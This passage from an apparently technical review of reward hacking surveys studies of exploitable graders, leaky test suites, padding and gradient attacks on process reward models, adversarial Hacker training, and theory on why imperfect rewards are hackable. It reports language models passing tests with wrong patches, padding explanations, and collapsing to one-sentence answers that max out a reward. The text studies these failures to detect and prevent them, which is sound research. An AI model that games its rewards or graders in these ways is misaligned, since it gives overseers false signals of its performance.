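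Rajan also has direct evidence that attacks can miss flaws. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spent up to an hour on each of 61 science tasks trying to fool the grader and never succeeded. Rajan then damaged correct outputs for 40 science tasks by rule, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran 780 damaged versions through the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Claude had attacked four of those five graders without success.

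### False alarms

A patch written as an exploit may pass the tests because it is correct. Sonnet 4 wrote passing patches for 14 tasks, but for three of them the only passing patches were copies of the gold patch. Counting those three would have raised the share of hackable tasks from 22.4% to 28.6%. Without access to the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5 still reproduced it in 31% of its passing "exploits". The model may have memorized it, or the real fix may have been the shortest way to pass the tests.

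To remove false alarms, Rajan first compared the text of each passing patch with the gold patch. Another model then wrote a script that ran both on 6 to 12 inputs and recorded any differences. Rajan had also read 20 of the patches before running the scripts, and both methods identified the same ones as behaving like the gold patch.

Leaderboard results can't replace these checks. Across 134 public submissions, models solved the 14 tasks with unchecked flags 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Random sets of tasks matched for difficulty produced a gap at least that large 8% of the time, so the gap is not clear evidence that the flagged tasks had weak tests. Without the three false alarms, the gap fell to 7.6 points, which random sets reached 25% of the time.

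Sonnet 5.5's checked flags gave a gap of 28.6 points in one run. Flagging every task whose tests the model had passed, honestly or not, gave almost the same gap, 27.1 points, so most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass. When Rajan pooled the three runs and adjusted for task difficulty, hackable tasks still had a modestly higher pass rate (p = 0.014).

Rajan ran the same checks on patches that nobody had written as attacks. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B was fine-tuned on 5,016 recorded attempts at software tasks, selected because they passed the tests. The tests therefore acted as the reward, although this was not reinforcement learning. Of the 873 patches that Rajan could compare with the reference fix, 169 (19.4%) behaved differently from it on a case that the task description mentioned.

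Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. It judged 91 harmless, for example because only the order or format of the output differed, and left 18 undecided. With a second model's review, the estimate is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree that a fix is wrong and 10.5% if either one is enough. No person checked these verdicts, but they are good evidence that coding agents produce wrong patches that earn a reward even when nobody asks them to cheat. The comparison cost $45.88 in API fees.

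Repairs need the same care, because most of the repair tests a language model wrote for these tasks rejected the gold patch. In a run that didn't screen out such tests, a language-model judge reported that new tests had fixed seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one fix.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) adds a safeguard against repairs that are too strict. One model attacks the verifier, another repairs it, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. If the third model can't, the system undoes the repair. When an experiment replaced the third model with a single reference solution, the repairs blocked a legitimate programming function along with the exploits. The loop stops when repeated attacks fail, and the paper then rightly claims only that the task is "robust against the current hacker".

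*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses a similar loop in which the attacker can also read the verifier's code. Rajan reports that the loop cut Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

### Stress tests for process reward models

A learned reward has no code to inspect for bugs, but its scores should not change when only the form of an answer changes. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five process reward models on 4,687 maths solutions, about half of which contained a deliberate error. They padded solutions with restatements of earlier work, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or added phrases such as "clearly". None of these edits should change whether the solution is correct.

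The effect of padding depends on how the reward combines step scores. If it averages k steps with a mean score of r̄, and the padding adds m steps with a mean score of r_pad, then

change in score = (m / (k + m)) × (r_pad − r̄)

For example, a six-step solution that averages 0.6 rises to 0.7 if three added restatements score 0.9 each. The table shows how often each edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%.

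| Process reward model | Correlation with correctness before edits | Padding | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The model with the highest correlation before the edits also had the scores that were easiest to inflate by padding. RLHFlow looks the most robust on this test, but a reward that gave every solution the same score would pass it perfectly, and RLHFlow's scores had little to do with correctness even before the edits.

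Average scores can hide exploits. Padding slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's mean score, even though it raised the scores of 22.4% of solutions by more than 10%. Reordering cut the model's correlation with correctness from 0.381 to 0.229, partly because the scores of wrong solutions rose while those of right ones stayed about the same.

These edits reveal a bias, which is not always an exploit. A padded correct solution is still correct, so the bias does most harm when it ranks wrong solutions above correct ones. The results also apply only to rewards that average step scores. If the reward is the lowest step score, padding can't raise it unless it changes the scores of existing steps.

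This test can also give false alarms, because an edit sometimes breaks the solution and a lower score may then be justified. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had broken the answer or the reasoning, compared with 3.6% of the padded versions. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases the annotators found, but some probably remain among the unchecked solutions. A model that passes the test has resisted only three simple kinds of edit, and the researchers say attacks that adapt to the model may find other weaknesses.

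In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the reward model's gradients, which show how its score responds to small changes in the input, to choose up to 100 tokens to insert into wrong solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the tokens raised a small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The same attack failed on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose average score fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

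The researchers then trained a policy with the Qwen model's score as its only reward. Within 100 steps the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence saying that it would solve the problem.

The gradient attack probably missed this exploit because it could only add text to a solution that already contained an error. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the wrong step kept the score low whatever the attack added. The policy could leave out the wrong step, along with the rest of the solution. The attack's failure therefore showed only that adding text to a flawed solution didn't work.

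### Training an attacker against a frozen reward

An attacker that can write whole answers avoids this restriction. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a language model called the Hacker against a fixed reward model. They also train the Auditor, a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal features and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises the average of

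r(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)

minus a KL penalty. With λ = 0.5, as in the paper, the Auditor term costs the Hacker only 0.05 points when A is 0.9, but 1.15 points when A is 0.1. The Hacker therefore learns to get high scores with answers that the Auditor takes for good ones, while the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's latest answers.

The Hacker is itself a policy. It starts from the same supervised model as the policy that the developer wants to train, and it learns by PPO on the same reward. Without the Auditor term, it would have the same objective as ordinary preference tuning. The gibberish attack also trained a policy, though an unusual one. A developer can use these methods to find exploits before the main training run, but they still require training a policy. They also save little compute if the attacker is as large as the target. Beigi and colleagues report about 72 hours of training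 on eight GPUs, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

In return, the exploits are more realistic. The KL penalty keeps the Hacker close to normal language, so reinforcement learning starting from the initial policy can reach any exploit the Hacker finds. Such an exploit is stronger evidence of gameability than gibberish or a patch written on request. An empty search shows only that this Hacker found nothing with its particular settings and random seed.

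High scores alone don't identify exploits, because the Hacker may also earn them with genuine answers. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on the reward multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate, its yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because that objective also favours genuine answers. They compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that had similarly high rewards. The Auditor gave the genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and the exploits 0.21, while GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34.

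Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor's false-positive and false-negative rates were between 4% and 9%. The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 to 0.84, which is too low to fit those error rates on the same data, so the two results presumably come from different test sets. An Auditor trained to detect flattery also detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code tests was much weaker, with an area under the curve of 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

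Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training a new policy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of cheating on code tests was 3.8% before reinforcement learning, 56.9% after ordinary PPO and 18.4% after PPO with the Auditor. The Auditor prevented most of the cheating, but the rate was still almost five times what it was before training.

Developers can also harden the reward model by retraining it on the attacks. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained on the hardened reward models did better than those trained on the originals. The most heavily hardened version had a higher loss than the original on held-out data, so a developer using an ordinary accuracy check might have rejected it.

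## Can an audit before training predict what training will do?

Audits before training have correctly predicted what kind of failure a reward will cause and which tasks it will affect, but they have predicted the amount of damage poorly. This evidence comes from a few studies that measured a reward and then trained on it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared two rubric verifiers this way, and the policy trained on the verifier that agreed less with a trusted panel hacked more. Other studies test a wider range of flaws or make predictions that training could prove wrong.

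### A task with an exact true reward

Most experiments have to grade the trained policy with another imperfect judge, but Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program can calculate the true reward. The task uses authorization policies, ordered lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. They are called rulebooks here because "policy" already means the language model.

Each case describes an attempted action using features such as the tool, the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out the decision for every one. The language model gets the case, the rulebook and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. The reward depends on whether the explanation cites the features that determined the decision.

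To find those features, the program fixes some of a message's features and varies all the others. If the decision never changes, the fixed features are a sufficient reason for it. That reason is minimal if no smaller part of it is also sufficient. For example, if the only relevant rule blocks messages that contain credentials and go to a public website, the minimal reason for blocking such a message is those two features together.

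An explanation's precision is the share of its cited features that belong to a minimal reason. Its recall is the share of a minimal reason's features that it cites, using the best match if there are several minimal reasons. The true reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. With ten features, the example works out as follows.

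| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both decisive features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| One decisive feature | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| All ten features | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

### Auditing seven flawed verifiers

Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of flawed verifier, each with one change to this calculation. The outcome-only verifier checks only that the explanation states the right decision. The sufficiency proxy scores how close the cited features come to guaranteeing the decision, and the recall-only verifier ignores precision. Of the other four, one randomly flips whether each feature counts as cited, one treats similar features as the same, one uses an outdated rulebook with one rule missing, and one has a language model pick out the cited features.

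For the audit, a program wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 cases: faithful, half complete, padded with every feature, bare, wrong about the decision, and full of irrelevant features. Templates fixed which features each explanation cited, so the true reward was known exactly and most of the audit needed no language model.

The audit produces a selection error, with ties counted as half an error, and a signed gap, which is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if its signed gap is positive and pessimistic if the gap is negative.

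In the credentials example, the sufficiency proxy gives the ten-feature explanation the maximum score and the one-feature explanation a lower score, although their true rewards are 0.33 and 0.67, respectively. Over the whole audit, the proxy's selection error was 0.208. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because a faithful explanation and a padded one both state the right decision.

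### Four outcomes of training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier. At every step, the model wrote eight explanations of one case, and the program recorded their true rewards without using them in training. The final test used 96 cases from rulebooks that the model had not trained on. Before this training, the model's average true reward on those cases was 0.731. Training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

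The selection errors in this table differ slightly from those above because they come from a second audit, which used cases from the training rulebooks. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps with no signal | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
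| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 | Starvation |
| 5% random flips | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 | Dilution |
| 15% random flips | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| 30% random flips | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Outdated rulebook | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Merged features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 | No harm |
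| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 | No harm |

Padding an explanation with features that don't matter is reward hacking in the strict sense. In the first sufficiency run, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the proxy reward for the same explanations averaged 0.940. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, so its precision was 0.375 and its true reward was 0.55, but its proxy reward was 1.00. The explanations didn't get longer as they cited more features, so a length check would have missed the hack.

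Starvation happens when the scores saturate, meaning that every answer in a group gets the same top mark. The prompt in this task already states the decision, so the policy almost always repeats it correctly and the outcome-only verifier has nothing to distinguish. If a verifier accepts each answer independently with probability q, all eight answers in a group get the same verdict with probability

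q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

The chance that a group is saturated is under 1% at q = 0.5, 43% at q = 0.9 and 92% at q = 0.99. A tester can estimate q for each question from the initial policy's answers. With only one group per step, a saturated group wastes the whole step, whereas a larger batch would usually contain other groups that still provide a signal. Some trainers replace saturated groups with new ones, which saves computing time but can't make an outcome-only verifier reward better reasons.

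Random flips diluted the training signal. Flipping each of ten features 15% of the time changes the feature list for about 80% of explanations. This is much harsher than inverting 15% of verdicts, which policies in the noise-tolerance studies mostly withstood. The noisy verifiers also scored the policy too low. With 15% flips, the training score ended at 0.515 in the run whose true reward was 0.678.

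The harmless verifiers could be badly wrong about the level of the reward. In one run, the verifier with the outdated rulebook gave an average reward of 0.619 late in training, although the policy's true reward reached 0.875. It still ranked the explanations in nearly the right order, and group-based training mostly uses that order.

When selection error is substantial, the sign of the gap helps predict which kind of harm training will cause. The sufficiency proxy and the verifier with 15% flips had almost equal selection errors, but the proxy was optimistic and led to padding, while the verifier was pessimistic and led to dilution. Detecting starvation also requires a short pilot run. It is harder to predict whether a reward will cause dilution or no harm. The language-model judge had a slightly larger selection error than the verifier with 5% flips, yet it trained a better policy. Each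 of those results comes from one run, and the difference between them is smaller than the difference between the two runs with the exact reward.

### The damage relation

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the size of the damage, which they define as the final true reward after training on the exact reward minus the final true reward after training on the flawed one:

damage ≈ β × s × u

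Here, s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that provide a signal. The constant β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and 82 of the 150 steps provided a signal, so u was 0.547. The formula therefore gives damage of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207. The actual damage was 0.204, because the exact reward led to an average of 0.871 and the sufficiency proxy to 0.667.

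That close match is not a forecast, because the researchers ran the second audit after training these policies and fitted β to the same results. They also took u from the complete runs. A pilot at the start might give a different value, because scores under the sufficiency proxy saturate more often as the policy learns to pad. The researchers did predict the padding itself before the first sufficiency run, but they have no timestamped record of that prediction.

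The formula also underestimates the damage from starvation. If no step provides a signal, u is zero and the formula predicts no damage. But the policy would stay at 0.731 and miss the whole gain from the exact reward, so the damage as defined would be 0.140. This probably explains why the formula predicts 0.071 for the outcome-only verifier when the actual figure was 0.158.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones for the same amount of ranking error reaching the policy. That ratio depends on including u. Fitting their published data to selection error alone gives slopes of 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. A tester who has only the audit therefore can't assume that an optimistic verifier will reduce true reward more than a pessimistic one. An optimistic bias does indicate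 that the training score will overstate how good the policy is.

### What replicated and what did not

The team rebuilt the trainer in different software and recorded its own predictions before the new runs. The table shows results from the first set of these runs, which again used Qwen3-4B.

| Verifier | Predicted damage | Actual damage |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.311 | 0.084 |
| Outcome-only | 0.389 | 0.033 |
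| Outdated rulebook | 0.051 | −0.004 |
| Merged features | 0.065 | 0.040 |

The formula overestimated the damage every time and wrongly ranked the outcome-only verifier as the most harmful. The type of outcome was more predictable. In all ten runs, which covered two models and various settings, policies trained on the sufficiency proxy cited more features than those trained on the exact reward. The damage was positive in all ten runs and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, well below the original average of 0.218.

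Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. About half of the shortfall in damage comes from the comparison runs, where the exact reward led to an average of only about 0.80 across the seven replications with Qwen3-4B, against 0.871 originally. It is not known why the policy learned less from the exact reward in the replications.

The optimiser can matter more than the verifier. Under an early recipe with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates, the run with 15% flips fell to a true reward of 0.083. Even with the exact reward, one seed reached a true reward of only 0.401. An audit of the verifier alone would give the same result under both recipes.

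The researchers also converted 14 public rulebooks into the same format. The audit gave similar results, with selection errors of 0.488 for the outcome-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency proxy. But the untrained model already scored 0.759, and even the exact reward gave no signal at 85 of 150 steps. None of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage, so the experiment confirms that the audit results carry over to real rulebooks, but not that they predict what training will do there.

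### Predicting where a test suite will reward wrong code

An exact reward is rarely available, but a stricter check on the same tasks often is. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used one to predict which coding tasks would reward wrong programs. Its 250 training tasks come from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. The stricter check is MBPP+, an extended version that adds about a hundred tests per problem.

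Before training, the audit drew 16 programs per task from the initial policy. A task's leakiness is the fraction of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. If ten of the 16 pass the original tests and four of those ten fail the extra ones, leakiness is 0.4. The study then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps on the original tests and, separately, on the extra ones, using five random seeds.

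Across 216 tasks, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs in training that failed the extra tests, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On tasks with measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families, for which predictions were registered before the data existed.

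The forecast worked because training hardly changed the kinds of mistakes that earned a reward. The share of false positives stayed near 15%, and the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. The share didn't grow in 800-step runs with the two other families either, although for one of them a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected. If a policy had learned a new exploit during training, a forecast based on its first 16 answers would have been much less accurate.

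A leakiness of zero is weak evidence that any single task is clean. If only four of the 16 programs pass the original tests and all four are right, up to 60% of accepted programs could still be wrong. During training, false positives appeared on 74 tasks that the audit had scored as clean. The audit is more useful for deciding where to start repairs, since false positives were concentrated in few tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those 18 need their extra tests fixed instead.

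Leakage did no measurable harm overall. About half of the rewarded false positives in the main runs were genuinely wrong programs (95% interval 36% to 61%), as were 45% and 63% in the other two families. But the stricter tests led by only 0.2 points on held-out problems, with an upper limit of 0.75 points, half the margin the study had set in advance.

One reason may be that when the tests accepted both correct and incorrect programs in a group, both got the same advantage, so training didn't favour the incorrect ones. Only about 12% of groups with an accepted program had no correct program among those accepted. On held-out tasks whose leakiness had been measured, training with the stricter tests scored 1.6 points higher, a slight sign that leaky tests did harm there, but in the second model family it scored 1.4 points lower.

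### Calculating the push towards hacks

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, calculated whether the next update would favour hacks. The paper is mainly about using a strict verifier that is impractical to run on every answer. During training, a weak verifier scores every answer, the strict one checks some of those accepted, and any hack it detects gets a lower reward. They compared ways of choosing which answers to check and how heavily to penalise a detected hack.

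For each method they computed what they call the hack mass, J. It adds up the advantages of all the hacks in a sample of groups and divides by the number of answers in a group, K:

J = Σ over groups (1/K) × Σ over hacks (advantage)

Suppose a group has four hacks that score 1.2 and four failures that score 0.2. Each hack has an advantage of +0.94, so the group adds 0.47 to J. (The definition of standard deviation used in the earlier examples would give an advantage of +1.) If the strict verifier checks the whole group and each caught hack scores −0.8, the signs reverse and the group adds −0.47. If it checks the group only 28% of the time, the expected contribution is 0.72 × 0.47 − 0.28 × 0.47 = +0.21, so the average update still favours hacking.

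The experiments used two coding tasks with known loopholes. In one, the model could write its own test function and have the grader run it. In the other, it could change the target number its answer was supposed to reach. Li and colleagues calculated J on about 1,000 questions at the starting checkpoint, then trained for 40 steps. A negative J predicted that hacking would drop below 2% of answers by the last ten steps, and a positive J predicted that it would stay at 10% or more.

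The sign of J correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of 39 runs. The researchers had registered predictions in advance for 16 of the 39, and 13 of those were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds. Some of the correct predictions distinguished between similar methods. On the task with model-written tests, two methods used the same penalty and each checked a third of the accepted answers. The one that started with the groups with the fewest accepted answers cut late hacking to 0.16% or less in all three runs, while the one that checked groups in random order left it at 36% to 52%. A hack gains most when few other answers in its group are accepted, so catching it there has the largest effect.

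The size of J did not reliably predict how much hacking training would produce. In one test, a more elaborate way of choosing answers gave a more negative J than the simple method throughout training, but ended with more hacking, 48% against 31%. Forecasts also became unreliable as the policy changed. In one run, hacking was suppressed for about 15 steps and then returned. The researchers recalculated J and predicted less than 10% hacking, but when they continued the run, the rate was 40.5%.

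Even two methods with the same expected update can train different policies. Li and colleagues tested a correction that checks random groups and magnifies the effect of each check, so that the average update equals that of checking everything. On the task with the target number, policies trained this way had held-out accuracy 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than those trained with the simple method. When every accepted answer was checked, accuracy stayed within about two points of the simple method's. The loss therefore came from the randomness of the updates, which J does not include.

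The sign of J is not very informative for an ordinary verifier with no second check. Every hack that the verifier accepts gets the top reward, so J can't be negative, and it is positive whenever a hack is in the same group as a lower-scoring answer. The leaky test suite also gave wrong programs the top reward, yet their share didn't grow. J compares hacks with the group average, so it doesn't show whether hacks are becoming more common relative to correct answers that earn the same reward.

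Li and colleagues also started from policies that were already hacking in about a quarter of their answers. A sample from a clean initial policy might contain no hacks, and J would then be zero however flawed the verifier was. They note that they have not compared their forecasts with those of a simple baseline.

### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues forecast the training step at which hacks make up half of the answers. Their simulator gives each training question three probabilities, for correct answers, hacks and everything else. At each simulated step, it draws a group of answers from those probabilities, calculates their relative rewards and adjusts the probabilities. The rules for these adjustments come from real training runs, including how much rewarding a hack on one question encourages hacking on others.

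After being fitted to the ten small runs, the simulator forecast the median takeover step for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model, using only the recipe and that model's initial answers. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs of a recipe to predict five others. Across the recipes, the rank correlation between predicted and actual takeover steps was 0.85.

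Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose an order for the training questions. In real runs, the four orders they chose delayed the point at which hacking took over by an average of 96.6%, compared with four ordinary orders. Putting easy questions first, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives.

The simulator needs a detector for each hack and reference runs in which the hack occurs, so it can forecast how a known loophole will spread but can't find a new one. The target runs also used questions from the same pool as the reference runs.

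### Previewing the trained policy

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tried to predict the trained policy itself by combining policies trained earlier on other rewards. The method starts from the formula for the RL optimum with a KL penalty. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the new optimum is

log π_new = log π₀ + α₁(log π₁ − log π₀) + α₂(log π₂ − log π₀) + … + constant

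Suppose training for formality makes an answer four times as likely, and training for brevity makes it half as likely. Ignoring the normalizing constant, training on the average of the two rewards would multiply the answer's probability by √4 × √0.5 = 1.41. Hamidieh and colleagues approximate this rule by applying it one token at a time. To find the weights for a new reward, they score a small set of answers with it and fit those scores to the changes in probability that the earlier policies produced.

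The previews were checked against policies trained on the same rewards. When the new reward combined old ones, the previews usually came close. For a reward that mixed correct maths answers with a preferred length, the preview's accuracy was within 1.3 points of the trained policy's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. For combinations of reward models, the previews achieved 78% to 108% of the gain from training.

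Rewards that were not combinations of old ones were harder to preview. Before generating anything, the method calculates how much of the new reward's variation the earlier policies explain on answers left out of the fit. Hamidieh and colleagues call this coverage (which is different from test-set coverage). For 3 of the 23 well-explained rewards and 15 of the 27 poorly explained ones, the preview both missed more than half of the gain and ended no closer to the trained policy than the initial policy was. Coverage works less well for comparing sets of earlier policies. In one set, it was near zero for rewards whose previews still achieved more than half of the gain.

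A preview can earn about the same reward as the trained policy without behaving like it. When the earlier policies came from offline training on fixed answer pairs, previews of combined rewards achieved most of the gain in reward, but only 13 of 32 were closer to the trained policy than the initial policy was. When the earlier policies were trained by reinforcement learning, all 43 previews were closer. This closeness matters more than the average score to a tester looking for side effects.

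The method is clearly useful for detecting distributional bias, because a tester can read the preview's answers and see whether they have become longer or vaguer. It is less promising for rare exploits, because if none of the scored answers contains an exploit, the fit has no data on the reward an exploit would earn. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this risk but have not tested whether their previews reveal such failures.

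### What each method requires

The methods need different things from the tester, and they answer different questions.

| Study | What the tester needs | What it predicts | Largest policy trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arunkumar and colleagues | The true reward for prepared texts, and a short pilot run | Type of outcome | 4 billion parameters |
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Stricter tests, and 16 answers per task from the initial policy | Which tasks will reward wrong answers | 1.5 billion |
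| Li and colleagues | A strict verifier, and a policy that already hacks | Whether hacking will persist | 4 billion |
| Deng and colleagues | A detector for known hacks, and about ten small training runs | When hacking will take over | 4 billion |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Policies trained from the same model on other rewards | The trained policy's scores and behaviour | 1.7 billion |

All but the last depend on a better check than the reward under test. That check only has to grade a sample, whereas a training run needs a reward for every answer at every step. The leakiness audit, for example, ran the stricter tests on 4,000 programs. The preview method can build the policy without a better check, but someone still has to judge whether the resulting answers are good. The training reward can't be used for that judgment. In the simulation in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the same training record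 was compatible with correctness changing in several different ways.

No study in the table trained a language model with more than 4 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps. Some evidence suggests that stronger policies could behave differently. In Arunkumar and colleagues' replication, the damage from the sufficiency proxy was 0.017 when Phi-3.5-mini had received brief supervised training, and 0.087 when longer supervised training had made it better at the task. The difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, but the verifier and its audit result were the same in both runs.

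## Which failures can no test without a trained policy rule out?

A test without a trained policy can't rule out errors on answers it doesn't include, or errors that its standard of correctness shares with the reward. Several mathematical results make these limits precise. Most concern the worst case, so they prove that a failure is possible but not that it is likely.

### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

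In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the average proxy reward can never lower the average true reward.

A proxy reward can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0. One policy always gives the middle answer, and another gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer the other half. On average, the first policy gets more true reward than the second (0.6 versus 0.5) but less proxy reward (0.4 versus 0.5).

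Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can randomise freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same value and is therefore useless. For a model that writes one answer per prompt, the rankings match exactly only when the proxy equals the true reward times a single positive constant, plus any amount that depends only on the prompt. The flattened reward in the Pythia experiments fails this condition because it shrinks the scores on only half of the prompts. A policy that gained a little true reward on the other half and lost a lot on the shrunk half would score higher under the flattened reward.

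The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of the best and worst policies, since two unhackable rewards must agree on which policies those are. Varying the proportions produces every value in between, so any other policy has one mixture that matches its true reward and one that matches its proxy reward. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. The rewards can therefore be unhackable only if the two mixtures are always the same, which means that the rewards rank all policies identically. Considering only policies that the proxy rates as nearly optimal, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem.

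Restricting the choice to a finite set of policies does help. In an example from the paper, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans each room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the robot can randomise, even the two-room proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the attic on half of all days earns 0.5 points under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 1 point under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

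Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without ranking them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's condition, because the theorem fails if every policy in the set is a mixture of the same two policies. A developer still has to find the proxy, since the theorem only shows that one exists.

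Language models fall between the two cases. Their weights vary continuously, so they can produce infinitely many policies, but even billions of weights can't produce every possible distribution over long answers. The impossibility theorem applies only to sets of policies that contain every small variation of some policy, so it doesn't strictly prove that every imperfect reward for a language model is hackable. For infinite sets without this property, the paper gives one example where an unhackable proxy exists and one where the same kind of proxy fails.

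### A small average error can hide a large loss

Testers usually report a reward's average error, but that error doesn't limit the damage from training. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a test set can guarantee accuracy only on its own data distribution, and optimising the reward shifts the data away from that distribution.

A simple bound shows how much coverage a guarantee would need. Suppose the reward's average error on the test answers is ε, and training makes no answer more than C times as common as it is in the test. Then

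|average proxy reward − average true reward| ≤ C × ε

for the trained policy. If a reward's only error is to score the one-in-ten-thousand exploit a full point too high, its average error is 0.0001. The gap is at most 0.0016 points under best-of-16, where C is at most 16, but it can reach a full point under reinforcement learning, where C can be 10,000.

The average error would have to be at most 0.000005 to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 points despite a 10,000-fold increase. For an accept-or-reject verifier, that is one wrong verdict in 200,000. Confirming this rate with 95% confidence would take about 600,000 labelled answers on which the verifier makes no errors. If the test distribution never produces the exploit, no value of C is large enough.

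### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Some methods compare two reward functions directly. The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed is called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes differences that can't change which policy is best, such as bonuses that cancel out over a whole episode. For a model that writes one answer per prompt, this means subtracting each prompt's average score. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and converts it into a distance:

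distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that training perfectly on the wrong reward loses at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, which is zero if only one step matters. K measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward visits a situation more often than the test does. At a correlation of 0.9998, the distance is only 0.01. But if K is 10,000, the bound is 1,600 times the size of the true reward, which guarantees nothing.

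Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show how this can go wrong. The task is to steer around a wall to a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. The table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2.

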